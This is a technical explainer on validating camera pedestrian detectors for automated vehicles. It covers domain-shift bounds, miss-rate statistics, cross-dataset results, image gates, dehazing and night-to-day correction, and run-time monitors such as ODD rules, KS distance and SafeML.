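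$\mathcal H$ is the set of all classifiers that the developer's design can produce with different weights. Any two of them disagree on some share of the validation images and on some share of the road images. The term $\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs. Estimating it requires no labels, because it depends only on whether the classifiers agree.

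The square-root term allows for chance and depends on the number of unlabelled images from each side, $m'$, the accepted probability of error, $\delta$, and the VC dimension, $d$, which measures how flexible the set of classifiers is. This term alone makes the bound useless for a neural network. With a VC dimension of one million, a developer would need about ten trillion images from each side to reduce the term to one percentage point.

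The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error, on the validation data plus the road, that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can achieve, and more data would not reduce it. If no network of this design can recognise people in fog at the camera's resolution, $\lambda$ is large on a foggy route, however well the detector does on the validation data. Since $\lambda$ includes an error rate on the road, nobody can measure it without knowing which road images contain pedestrians. Ben-David and colleagues concentrate on cases where $\lambda$ is small, but a safety case would need evidence that it is. A developer could label a sample of road images, train a network on both kinds of data and use its errors as an estimate. But the same labels would let the developer count the pedestrians the detector misses in the sample, without estimating $\lambda$.

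### Reweighting the miss rates

A developer who knows the miss rate in each condition can compute the road miss rate by multiplying each rate by the condition's share on the road and adding the results. In the example, this gives 3.7%. Weighting each pedestrian in the validation data by the ratio in the table's last column gives the same result. A miss at night then counts twice and a miss by day counts 0.71 times.

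*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare road tests from different weeks and gives two conditions for it. Every kind of situation that occurs on the road must also occur in the test data, and the average result for each kind must be the same in both.

An unlisted condition violates the first requirement. If 1% of encounters occur in a condition nobody thought of, the detector might miss all of those pedestrians. The worst case is then 0.99 × 3.7% + 1%, or about 4.7%. The 3.7% estimate does not account for this possibility, and the 1% is a guess.

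The second requirement can fail even if the list looks complete. Suppose all the night images in the validation data come from lit streets, where the detector misses 10% of pedestrians. On the road, half the night encounters are on unlit streets, where it misses 30%. The true miss rate at night is then 20%, and the overall rate is 5.7%, not 3.7%. The same can happen with features of the pedestrians. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors tend to miss people seen from the side more often, and these people are often crossing the road. If more people cross on the real route than in the validation data, the daytime miss rate may rise even though the light is the same. Splitting conditions more finely helps, but leaves fewer pedestrians in each.

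Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain. If the validation set has 1,000 independent pedestrians, only 100 are in night scenes, and their results now count double. The standard error of the overall miss rate rises from about 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points. In this example, the 1.2-point correction is still worth making.

Lu and colleagues train a network to condense each recorded traffic scene into 64 numbers, rather than relying on a list of conditions. They then train a classifier to predict from these numbers which of two test periods or regions a scene comes from. If the classifier is right in a share $a$ of cases, the total variation distance between the two sets of numbers is at least $2a-1$. Accuracy was 53.3% for different weeks in the same region and 66.5% for different regions in the same week, which gives distances of at least 0.07 and 0.33, respectively.

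The measured difference is a lower limit on the true difference between the two sets, but bounding the miss rate requires an upper limit. A classifier that tells the sets apart no better than guessing may be a poor classifier, so its failure does not show that the sets are alike.

The reweighting worked well in Lu and colleagues' road tests. They used one week of driving to predict how often the ride would be uncomfortable in two later weeks, and were off by 0.96% and 0.50% of the true values. The car can compute discomfort from its own movements and those of nearby road users. Missed pedestrians are harder because the scene descriptions come from the car's logs of the objects around it, and a pedestrian the car never detected would presumably not be in them. The method is also sensitive to how scenes are represented. When Lu and colleagues used 128 numbers per scene instead of 64, it found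 no local differences to correct.

### How many pedestrians are enough

Every miss rate in these calculations comes from a finite sample. If a detector misses a fraction $p$ of pedestrians, it finds all $n$ people in an independent random sample with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

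This rule gives the 300 images per scenario in the pairwise-testing example, where the limit is 1%. To bring the limit below one in 10,000, the detector has to find 30,000 pedestrians without a miss. If it misses one, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$. The networks of Feifel and colleagues that missed one of 348 near pedestrians have an observed miss rate of 0.3%, but an upper limit of about 1.4%.

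The rule applies separately to each condition. If a detector finds all 1,000 pedestrians in a sample, the upper limit on its miss rate for that mix of conditions is 0.3%. If only 100 of those pedestrians are in night scenes, the limit for night is 3%.

Video frames are not independent, because a detector that misses someone in one frame is likely to miss the same person in the next. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) lists 13,674 labelled people in the Caltech dataset, from ten hours of driving in Los Angeles, but only 1,273 different individuals. If a detector found them all, the rule of three would give an upper limit on its miss rate of 0.02% for 13,674 independent trials and 0.24% for 1,273. The problem is worse in datasets made for tracking. According to *BMD-45* (2026), the traffic-camera dataset UA-DETRAC has 1.21 million boxes but only about 8,200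 different vehicles, or almost 150 boxes per vehicle.

A standard correction divides the number of images by $1+(b-1)\rho$, where $b$ is the average number of images per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same person. For Caltech, $b$ is 10.7, so with a correlation of 0.5 the 13,674 labels are equivalent to about 2,330 independent ones, and the limit is 0.13%.

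Even different people are not fully independent test cases if they appear on the same street on the same rainy afternoon. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that data from vehicles in operation can cluster by route and weather, change over time, and contain related failures. Its statistical results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the environment, so a developer who retrains the detector cannot simply add the new tests to the old count.

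### Detectors on unfamiliar datasets

Tests across datasets run the same detector on different sets of images. Hasan and colleagues trained detectors on Caltech or on CityPersons, whose images come from 27 cities in and around Germany, and tested them on both. They counted people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, known as the "reasonable" subset. The figures are log-average miss rates.

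| Detector | Trained on CityPersons, tested on CityPersons | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech | Trained on Caltech, tested on Caltech | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 11.0% | 12.1% | 5.0% | 43.7% |
| BGCNet | 8.8% | 10.2% | 4.1% | 41.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.4% | 11.8% | 9.7% | 40.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 36.5% |

A developer who trained and validated Cascade R-CNN on Caltech would have expected a miss rate of 6.2% but got 36.5% in the German cities. When the detector was trained on the German images and tested on Caltech, the miss rate fell from 11.2% to 8.8%, because the Caltech images are easier. The total variation distance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict that the miss rate will rise sixfold in one direction and fall in the other.

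BGCNet had the lowest miss rate whenever the training and test images came from the same dataset, but Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose design, did better whenever they came from different ones. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to designers tailoring detectors to particular benchmarks. They attribute the very high miss rates in the last column to Caltech's lack of variety and low number of people, about one for every three images.

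Datasets that look alike can still give different results. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, note that CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, a larger European dataset, strongly resemble each other in camera position, image resolution and geography. Yet in the 2020 tests, Cascade R-CNN trained on CityPersons went from 11.2% on that dataset to 17.4% on EuroCity Persons. Trained on EuroCity Persons, it went from 6.9% on that dataset to 10.9% on CityPersons. Both figures rose by more than half.

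Newer tests mostly report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) trained the detector YOLOv7 on 6,000 images from KITTI. It scored 88.0 for pedestrians on KITTI and 11.1 on BDD100K, the US dataset. When trained on 6,000 images from BDD100K instead, it scored 67.3 on BDD100K and 64.1 on KITTI.

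A separate comparison used 8,000 BDD100K images. The score on BDD100K was slightly higher, at 68.7, but the score on KITTI was only 49.0. A developer with only BDD100K for validation would have considered the two networks almost equally good, although they differed by 15 points on KITTI.

Training on more images does not necessarily help. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a dataset for infrared cameras, reports that detectors trained on the LLVIP dataset did poorly on other datasets, although LLVIP is far larger than most of them.

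Large pre-trained vision models have reduced the problem. *GIFT* (2026) adapts one such model, DINOv2, using only images from sunny days. Its average precision for people was 80.7 in sunshine and 68.8 in fog. With a different detection head, its average score for people, cyclists and bicycles fell by about half on rainy nights, from 71.6 in sunshine to 36.8. The score of an older model, Faster R-CNN, fell by more than four fifths in the same comparison, from 48.7 to 9.0. *VFM⁴SDG* (2026), a similar study, describes the losses under severe changes as mostly missed detections, which for a vehicle means missing people more often than braking needlessly.

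Part of any drop in scores between datasets may come from different labelling rules. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) checked this for objects of all kinds by also accepting labels with similar meanings. The scores improved a little, but most of the drop remained.

These tests are harsher than those a careful developer should face, because the camera, country and annotators often all differ at once. A carmaker that validates with its own camera in the city where its cars will drive can expect a smaller change in results. But it cannot work out the size of that change from the validation score, so it has to test on separately collected, labelled images from the road.

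### Which misses a benchmark counts

Even a correctly predicted benchmark miss rate may be a poor measure of safety. The "reasonable" subset selects pedestrians by the height of their bounding box and how much of them is visible. Feifel and colleagues show an image in which this subset leaves out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. In the CityPersons validation images, they counted 348 clearly visible pedestrians near the car and 1,269 farther away, so distant pedestrians dominate the benchmark score.

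The study compared four ways of extracting image features, with eleven training runs for each. The right-hand column covers only the near pedestrians, and only ghost detections count as false positives there.

| Feature extraction | Benchmark miss rate | Near pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |

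BGC-HRNet-w32 is best in both columns, but the order of the other three is reversed. For near pedestrians, the 95% confidence intervals of FPN-ResNet-50 and CSP-ResNet-50 overlap widely, so chance could explain the difference between them. Chance does not readily explain the higher miss rate of MDLA-UP-34. A developer who chose MDLA-UP-34 over FPN-ResNet-50 for its better benchmark result would probably have chosen the detector that is worse at detecting people close to the car.

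The benchmark's averaging is another problem. The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds, which allow between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image, but a car uses only one threshold at a time. If the miss rate is 1% at one threshold and 25% at another, their geometric mean is 5%, which is not the miss rate at either. The log-average miss rate is also not a share of pedestrians, so the distance bound and the reweighting formula do not apply to it. Average precision has the same drawback. To use the bound or the formula, a developer needs the miss rates at the threshold the car will use.

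In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues criticise standard measures for ignoring a pedestrian's distance, speed and direction. They tested a segmentation network in the CARLA simulator on 1,196 pedestrians between 2 and 120 metres away, and found that the IoU fell roughly linearly with distance. The average over all pedestrians therefore depends on how many distant ones the test images contain. They propose treating each nearby pedestrian as a test that the network must pass. For their test images, they found a detection criterion under which the network detected everyone within a given distance. But the training and test images all showed the same simulated town, by day and in the same weather, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would perform in other conditions.

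Benchmarks also count single images, so they do not distinguish a pedestrian missed briefly from one missed during the vehicle's whole approach. Counting approaches instead of images would make this distinction and avoid treating many frames of the same person as independent evidence.

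## Checking and correcting the camera image before detection

Once developers know the conditions in which a detector misses many pedestrians, they can have the vehicle's software check or correct each image before detection. The 2018 safety case lists this as pre-processing, which covers two mechanisms. A gate measures a property of the image, such as its contrast, and suspends detection or gives its results less weight when the value is poor. A correction changes the pixels to make the image more like the training images, for example by brightening it. The two need different evidence because a gate that triggers too often reduces driving time, while a faulty correction can remove a pedestrian from the image.

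### Which factors harm detection

The gate in the 2018 safety case suspends classification when an image has very low contrast. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, tested whether contrast and 20 other factors limit detectors. They trained six networks on more than 200,000 simulated images, and also trained five of them on real images from CityPersons. They plotted the share of pedestrians within 50 metres of the camera that were detected against each factor.

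They counted a factor as limiting only if performance varied with it regardless of how often each of its values occurred in the training data. If a network does badly in fog only because it was trained on few foggy images, adding more may solve the problem without a gate.

Nine factors met this condition, and occlusion had the strongest effect. The others were distance, height in the image, crowding, fog, wet roads, and the strength of edges in the whole image, in the background and along the pedestrian's outline. Contrast and brightness did not qualify.

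Bayzidi and colleagues calculate contrast as the standard deviation of the grey values divided by 128. If half the pixels have a value of 100 and half a value of 150, the contrast is 25/128, or about 0.2, wherever in the image those pixels are. A bright sky can therefore give an image high contrast even if a person in a black jacket has almost no visible outline against a dark wall.

This does not prove that low contrast is harmless. Bayzidi and colleagues judged the factors partly by looking at the curves, and they advise against ruling out the remaining factors before repeating the test with more balanced training data. A bigger problem for a gate is that five of the nine limiting factors (occlusion, distance, height, crowding and outline) describe an individual pedestrian. The software cannot measure how much of a person is hidden until it has found that person.

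Image quality does not reliably predict detection performance. In *A Structured Analysis of the Video Degradation Effects on the Performance*, Berger (2021) compressed 1,026 KITTI images, each showing one pedestrian, with four video codecs, each at 52 quality settings, in colour and in greyscale, which produced 426,816 images. The detector YOLOv3 found 68.8% of the pedestrians in the originals and between 72.1% and 73.6% with the best settings for each codec, although compression discards information. Some of this improvement may be luck, since these are the best of 52 settings tested on the same images.

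In greyscale, even the best settings gave 58.8% to 63.5%. The detector did 5 to 10 percentage points worse than on the original images, but a gate that measures contrast in grey values would hardly register the loss of colour.

The right factors also depend on the component that uses the image. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) describes a check for regions where a camera image has lost its detail. It flags glare and fog but not rain, because rain streaks leave the local texture intact. That was acceptable for the driving model in the study, whose collision rate did not change in rain. But Eje, Kolade and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection*, found that simulated heavy rain was worse than any level of darkness for four detectors of potholes and speed bumps, which kept only 24% to 31% of their normal score. Developers therefore have to test the detector that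 the check is meant to protect.

### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, developers sort labelled validation images by the measured factor and compute the miss rate in each range. Here is an invented example for a gate that measures edges in the whole image:

| Edges in the image | Share of pedestrian encounters | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 1% | 40% |
| Weak | 4% | 12% |
| Moderate | 10% | 4% |
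| Strong | 85% | 2% |

Without a gate, the detector misses 3.0% of pedestrians. If the gate rejects images with very weak edges, the detector misses 2.6% of pedestrians in the remaining images. Also rejecting images with weak edges lowers this to 2.2%, and rejecting those with moderate edges as well lowers it to 2.0%. The last step raises the share of encounters in which the vehicle cannot rely on the detector from 5% to 15%, but lowers the miss rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

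If driving time follows the same shares, a gate that closes for weak and very weak edges is shut for an average of three minutes per hour. But fog can last for hours, so passengers may lose the service for whole mornings in November.

The miss rate for the worst images is the least certain. If the validation data contain 1,000 pedestrians, only ten appear in images with very weak edges, so the standard error of the 40% miss rate is about 15 percentage points. Developers should also confirm the threshold on images they did not use to choose it.

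Switching the detector off entirely would be wasteful, because it still finds 82% of the pedestrians in the two weakest ranges combined. It is safer to keep its boxes but stop treating a missing box as evidence of a clear road. The 2018 safety case suggests a related measure, adjusting the confidence scores after detection for small objects, motion blur and poor light. In either case, the gate reduces risk only if the vehicle then drives more cautiously. The gate also reacts only to factors that someone has listed, unlike the learned anomaly detectors used in run-time monitoring.

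The measurement itself takes time. Eje and colleagues usually needed 1.2 milliseconds to compute an image's average brightness on a Jetson Nano, a small on-board computer. The check in *Hidden Hazards* took 92 milliseconds. In that time, a car at 60 km/h travels 1.5 metres and a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers almost three new images.

### Brightening dark images

Eje and colleagues also tested a correction that uses a small network to estimate how strongly each part of the scene is lit, then divides the pixel values by that estimate. Where the estimate is 0.2, a pixel value of 20 becomes 100, and random sensor noise of 3 levels becomes 15.

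They trained the four detectors on normal images and artificially darkened the validation images. They then compared three options: leaving the images alone, brightening all of them, and using a "router" that chooses how to treat each image based on its average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The router leaves an image unchanged at 0.40 or above, brightens it moderately between 0.20 and 0.40, and removes noise and brightens it strongly below 0.20. The figures are average precision.

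| Detector | Dusk, unchanged | Dusk, all brightened | Dusk, router | Night, unchanged | Night, all brightened | Night, router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 86.1 | 72.2 | 84.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 65.7 |
| YOLOv12n | 86.7 | 70.6 | 82.9 | 57.0 | 60.1 | 57.7 |
| YOLOv8n | 85.5 | 71.3 | 83.6 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 55.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 75.5 | 52.3 | 68.7 | 54.8 | 44.2 | 40.7 |

Brightening every dusk image cut the scores by 16% to 31%. The router avoided most of this loss, but all four detectors still did best at dusk on unchanged images. The average dusk image has a brightness of 0.33, so the router tends to brighten images that the detectors could already handle. When a third, even darker level is included, the router beat unchanged images in only 3 of 12 cases, while brightening every image did so in 5.

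The router did better on separate test images, where three of the detectors stayed within 0.7 points of their unchanged dusk score and RT-DETR gained 7.1 points at night. Eje and colleagues had set the thresholds from brightness alone. Thresholds based on each detector's results would probably work better, but setting them would require labelling the images and repeating the work for every new detector.

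*A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) suggests that such losses occur because enhancement alters the features in an image, and a detector trained on well-lit images may not cope with the altered ones. *AMIEOD* (2026) uses a learned score instead of fixed thresholds to choose a brightening method for each image. The learned score may lead to better choices, but it is another trained component to justify in the safety case.

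Brightening also slows detection. YOLOv8n, the fastest of the four, processed 25.8 images per second without it, 18.2 with moderate brightening and 13.5 with strong brightening.

### Removing haze and rain

Fog weakens the light from the scene and adds scattered light of its own. The usual model for a pixel that shows something at distance $d$ is

$$I=J\,t+A(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

where $I$ is the recorded value, $J$ the value in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ its density. A dehazing program estimates $t$ and $A$ and solves for $J$.

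Suppose a pedestrian's coat and the wall behind it differ by 60 brightness levels in clear air. In dense fog, with $\beta$ at 0.06 per metre, $t$ is 0.27 at 22 metres, so the difference falls to 16 levels. At 50 metres, $t$ is 0.05 and the difference is 3 levels. To restore the original difference, the program has to divide by 0.05, which also amplifies a sensor error of 2 levels to 40. Dehazing therefore works best for people close enough to be partly visible already.

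The alternative to dehazing images is to train the detector on foggy ones. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) compared the two approaches in the CARLA simulator, on 7,188 test images for each of three fog densities. The detector trained on clear images scored 69.2 in clear air. The table shows its scores in fog, with and without a 2009 dehazing method called the dark channel prior, alongside the scores of detectors trained on foggy images.

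| Visibility | Clear-trained, no dehazing | Clear-trained, dehazed | Fog-trained, no dehazing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 56.1 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| 100 m | 45.9 | 55.7 | 71.6 |
| 50 m | 27.2 | 43.8 | 64.7 |

Dehazing recovered 40% to 50% of the loss. Training the detector on foggy images recovered all of it in the two lighter fogs and 89% in the densest. The comparison somewhat favours training, because Panwar and colleagues trained a separate detector for each fog density, and a vehicle would have to select the right one. The test also covered only vehicles, and pedestrians may disappear sooner in fog because they are smaller.

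Information theory helps to explain the result. If $Y$ is whether a pedestrian is present, $X$ the camera image and $g(X)$ the corrected image, then

$$I(Y;g(X))\le I(Y;X)$$

where $I$ now stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A correction that works only from the current image cannot add evidence about this particular street. It can only make the existing evidence easier for a given detector to use, and training on fog does the same without an extra step that might discard some of it.

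Panwar and colleagues also tested a neural dehazer after tuning it on their own simulated images. Its output had a PSNR, computed against the clear originals, 10 to 13 dB higher than the 2009 method's, but the detector did practically no better with it. A correction can therefore greatly reduce the measured difference between road images and validation images without helping the detector find more.

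In other tests with synthetic fog, restoration also recovered only part of the loss. In *PhysDNet* (2026), the best dehazer recovered 55% of the loss on real driving images with added fog. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), a study of drone detection, also found that training with foggy images was more reliable than restoration.

Dehazing can also make detection worse when there is no fog. In *From Fog to Failure*, Kumar and Chadha (2025) dehazed the regions where a small first detector suspected an object. This raised the average precision of the detector YOLOv5x from 48.5 to 61.5 on foggy images but lowered it from 56.4 to 49.0 on clear ones. If these scores could simply be averaged over driving time, permanent dehazing would raise the average only if the vehicle spent more than 36% of its time in fog. A simpler dehazer in the same study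 improved both scores. Kumar and Chadha suggest dehazing only above a certain level of haze, which combines a check of the image with a correction.

Rain streaks hide small patches of the scene, so a program that removes the streaks has to fill in those patches from neighbouring pixels or earlier frames. Eje and colleagues left this to future work, although heavy rain caused the largest losses in their tests.

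### Turning night into day

A more ambitious correction makes a night image look like a daytime one. *Night-to-Day* (Althoupety, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns night images into day-like ones, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from real daytime images. The night and day training images do not have to show the same scenes, which is useful because nobody can photograph the same traffic by day and by night.

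Without further constraints, the generator can produce a convincing daytime street that has little in common with the original image. Althoupety and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the image's high-level features, as measured by another network, and large changes in average brightness. When they removed both penalties, the Faster R-CNN detector's average precision fell from 41.3 to 18.5.

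They tested the method on 910 night images with 3,013 people from BDD100K, and on 770 night images with 4,073 people from EuroCity Persons. They used standard detectors without retraining them.

| Translation | BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | BDD100K, FCOS | EuroCity, Faster R-CNN | EuroCity, FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.43 | 34.59 | 54.88 | 45.40 |
| New method | 41.27 | 36.08 | 56.93 | 46.12 |
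| EnlightenGAN | 40.75 | 35.44 | 56.31 | 46.13 |
| ToDayGAN | 35.81 | 29.58 | 51.79 | 43.61 |
| CycleGAN | 30.08 | 23.22 | 54.15 | 43.19 |

The new method gained between 0.72 and 2.05 points. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because Althoupety and colleagues tried three weights for the brightness penalty and apparently chose the best one on the same test images. With the worst of the three, the gain of 2.05 points would have been 1.37. The two older methods, CycleGAN and ToDayGAN, lowered the score in every test, by 0.7 to 3.1 points on EuroCity Persons and by 4.6 to 11.4 points on BDD100K. A developer who picked a well-known translator without testing it with the detector could therefore make a night-time system considerably worse.

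### Invented and erased pedestrians

Althoupety and colleagues found that CycleGAN and ToDayGAN introduced false positives, and that excessive brightening by EnlightenGAN caused both false positives and misses. *Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) examines how image translation models add objects that are not in the original image, but in the opposite direction, turning daytime images into night images for training. Real night images contain many lights, so a generator can get the discriminator to classify its images as real by adding tail lights and traffic lights where there are none.

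The invented objects make the images worse for training. A detector trained only on real daytime images scored 13.0 for people at night. Adding translated images lowered this score for four of the ten earlier methods tested, to 10.8 at worst, and lowered the score for traffic lights for all ten. Li and colleagues added a network that marks pixels outside the labelled boxes that resemble a labelled class, and penalised the generator for them. The score for people rose to 15.4.

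A similar incentive could arise when a vehicle converts night images into daytime ones. The generator might add a typical pedestrian to the pavement or cover a dark figure with plausible asphalt. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) warns that a translated image can look right for its new lighting while its pedestrians are distorted, displaced or missing, and requires that translation preserve them. Developers can check this on labelled images, but the vehicle has no labels while driving.

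The gate has to measure the original image. If the corrector erases a pedestrian, the corrected image may still be bright and sharp, so a gate placed after the corrector would not help.

Average scores can also hide pedestrians whom the detector misses only after correction. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians at night in the original images, and 85 in the corrected ones. The correction may have helped it find 40 people it had missed, but made it miss 25 it had found. In that case, running the detector on both images and keeping all the boxes would leave only the 60 people missed in both. This would roughly double the computing time for detection and produce more ghost detections.

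The 2018 goal tree lists pre-processing as evidence, but a corrector is a component of the vehicle, and its presence doesn't show that it works. It needs its own goal, such as "In the conditions in which it operates, the corrector causes the detector to lose at most one in 10,000 pedestrians that it would find in the original image." Counts of lost pedestrians are suitable evidence for testing this goal, and the 25 people lost in the example would refute it. To support the goal with 95% confidence, developers would need to test about 30,000 independent pedestrians whom the detector finds in the original images, and the detector would have to find all of them again in the corrected images. Further goals would have to cover invented pedestrians and processing time. Developers would also need to repeat the tests whenever they change the corrector or the detector, since a correction that suits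 one detector may harm another.

### When the camera processes images differently

Even without an added corrector, an image signal processor turns the sensor's raw measurements into a colour image before detection. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), it typically reconstructs the colours, adjusts white balance and tone, removes noise and sharpens edges, and errors can accumulate from step to step. Manufacturers usually tune these steps to please human viewers.

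The choice of processing steps can greatly affect detection. In *POS-ISP* (2026), YOLOv13 scored 26.9 on one detection measure with a camera's standard processing and 35.4 with processing optimised by machine learning.

Processing can also reduce differences between sensors. *ISP4ML* (2019) trained a network to classify images from one simulated sensor, then tested it on images from another. On raw images, its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 31.7%. With a processor tuned for each sensor, it lost only 4.3 percentage points. *UniISP* (2026) tested a learned processor on low-light photographs of people, bicycles and cars. After training only on images from a Sony camera, it reached an average precision of 32.1 on images from a Nikon, 2.1 points below a baseline that used raw images.

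A new sensor or an update to the camera's software can change the detector's input even if the network and the streets stay the same. Public datasets also typically store video with lossy compression, as Berger notes, while a vehicle may pass uncompressed images to its detector. A comparison of weather, light and road types would not reveal either difference.

If developers have stored the raw sensor data, they can test for such differences without driving the route again. They run the same recordings through the old and new processing and count the pedestrians the detector finds in only one version. If they have kept only the finished images, they cannot reconstruct what the new processing would have produced, so they have to collect and label new recordings.

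## Monitoring the detector and its assumptions while driving

Developers can rerun old recordings through a new camera or detector, but they have no recordings of the conditions a car will meet in the future. Run-time monitoring, another of the four kinds of evidence in the 2018 safety case, checks the detector and its assumptions during the drive. Image-quality gates are the simplest monitors, because they measure a property chosen in advance, such as contrast. Other monitors learn from data what is normal, or compare driving conditions with the written ODD. Monitors can assess single images, the last few seconds of images together, or the conditions around the car.

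### Judging each image

An autoencoder, the kind of network that Löhdefink and colleagues used to compare datasets, can also judge a single image. It compresses an image $x$ with $N$ pixel values and reconstructs it as $\hat x$. The monitor then computes the mean squared error and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$e(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2>\theta$$

To set $\theta$, a developer can compute the error for ordinary validation images and choose the value that 99% of the errors fall below. This fixes the share of ordinary images that cause an alarm at 1%, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular share of dangerous images will cause one. At 30 images per second, 1% is 18 false alarms a minute.

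Other monitors check the detector's internal features. One, called Outside-the-Box, records the smallest and largest value of each feature in the training data. If a feature ranged from 0 to 4.2 in training and a new image produces a value of 5, the monitor raises an alarm. This rule needs no separate threshold, but a single odd training image can widen the permitted range.

The signal that takes the least computation to monitor is the detector's own uncertainty, for example a low confidence score. It is least useful for missed pedestrians, because a person without a box has no score to check. Ordinary training also does not teach networks to lower their confidence for unfamiliar inputs. Some methods run the network several times with random units switched off and measure how much the boxes vary, which multiplies the computing time.

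### Checking the operating conditions

An ODD monitor can use fixed rules, because the ODD already lists what is allowed. An invented one for a city car could look like this:

| Condition | Source | Outside the ODD | Inside again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Position and map | Not on the approved list | On the approved list |
| Light | Light sensor | Below 800 lux | Above 1,200 lux |
| Rain | Sensor on the windscreen | Above 2 mm per hour | Below 1 mm per hour |
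| Visibility | Laser scanner | Below 150 m | Above 200 m |

Once per second, the software marks each condition as inside, outside or unknown. It raises an alarm if any condition is outside or unknown for three readings in a row. "Unknown" has to count as outside because a broken rain sensor doesn't show that the weather is dry. The gap between the two limits keeps the alarm from repeatedly switching on and off when the light level hovers around 1,000 lux.

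The sources can be wrong, because maps go out of date and a sensor on the windscreen does not measure the rain 50 metres ahead. A bigger limitation is that the detector can fail inside the ODD. The Uber test car in Tempe was within its ODD when it killed a pedestrian, so even a perfect ODD monitor would not have raised an alert.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore looks for unreliable detection within the ODD. In its example, a car approaches a stopped car, and its tracker retains detected objects through short gaps in detection. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. To be useful, a monitor has to raise its alarm well before the fourteenth miss.

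### Comparing recent images with the training data

Some changes are too slight to recognise in one image. A scratched lens or a software update may shift the detector's scores only a little, so the monitor has to pool many images to notice. *KS(conf)* (2018) compares a network's recent confidence scores with reference scores from normal operation. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

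$$D=\max_t\,|F_{\text{recent}}(t)-F_{\text{reference}}(t)|$$

$F(t)$ is the share of scores that are at most $t$. If 60% of the recent scores are at most 0.7, compared with 35% of the reference scores, $D$ is at least 0.25. For batches of 100 images, the published threshold is 0.193 if the developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 batches, and 0.244 for one per 100,000. At 30 images per second, a camera fills 1,080 batches per hour, so the lower threshold produces about one false alarm per hour and the higher one about one every 93 hours. These rates assume independent images, but successive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a real car would have more false alarms.

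SafeML, which Aslansefat and others introduced in 2020, applies several such distances to the inputs or features of a network. It left the number of images and the threshold to the user. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, proposed a procedure for choosing both:

1. Calculate how many samples a statistical test needs to tell operating data from training data. In their driving simulation the answer was 91. They added a margin of about 30% and used 120, or four seconds at 30 frames per second.
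2. Run the trained model on test data and collect its wrong outputs. The distance between these cases and a sample of the training data is the initial threshold.
3. Raise the threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, and choose the step with an acceptable balance between correct and false alarms.
4. On the road, fill a buffer with 120 samples, compute the distance, and trigger a response if it exceeds the threshold.

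The second step of the procedure has a weakness. On the road, nobody can sort the wrong outputs from the right ones, so the buffer contains both. For one of the models that Farhad and colleagues tested, the average distance was 0.019 for correct outputs and 0.083 for wrong ones. If a fifth of the outputs in a buffer are wrong, then, ignoring random variation, its distance is at most 0.8 × 0.019 + 0.2 × 0.083, or about 0.032, and would not exceed a threshold near 0.083.

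Their test avoided this problem by using only extreme cases. A good batch had at least 96 correct outputs out of 120, while a bad one had none. The model classified driving styles in CARLA as safe, moderate or dangerous, and did not detect pedestrians. The monitor worked reasonably well for moderate driving but much worse for dangerous driving. In a second test, on German traffic signs, the right and wrong outputs separated completely, but most of the wrong ones belonged to a type of sign that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

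*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists later uses of SafeML, including robotics and the inspection of wind turbine blades. It also notes that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML, although the citation is not evidence from testing.

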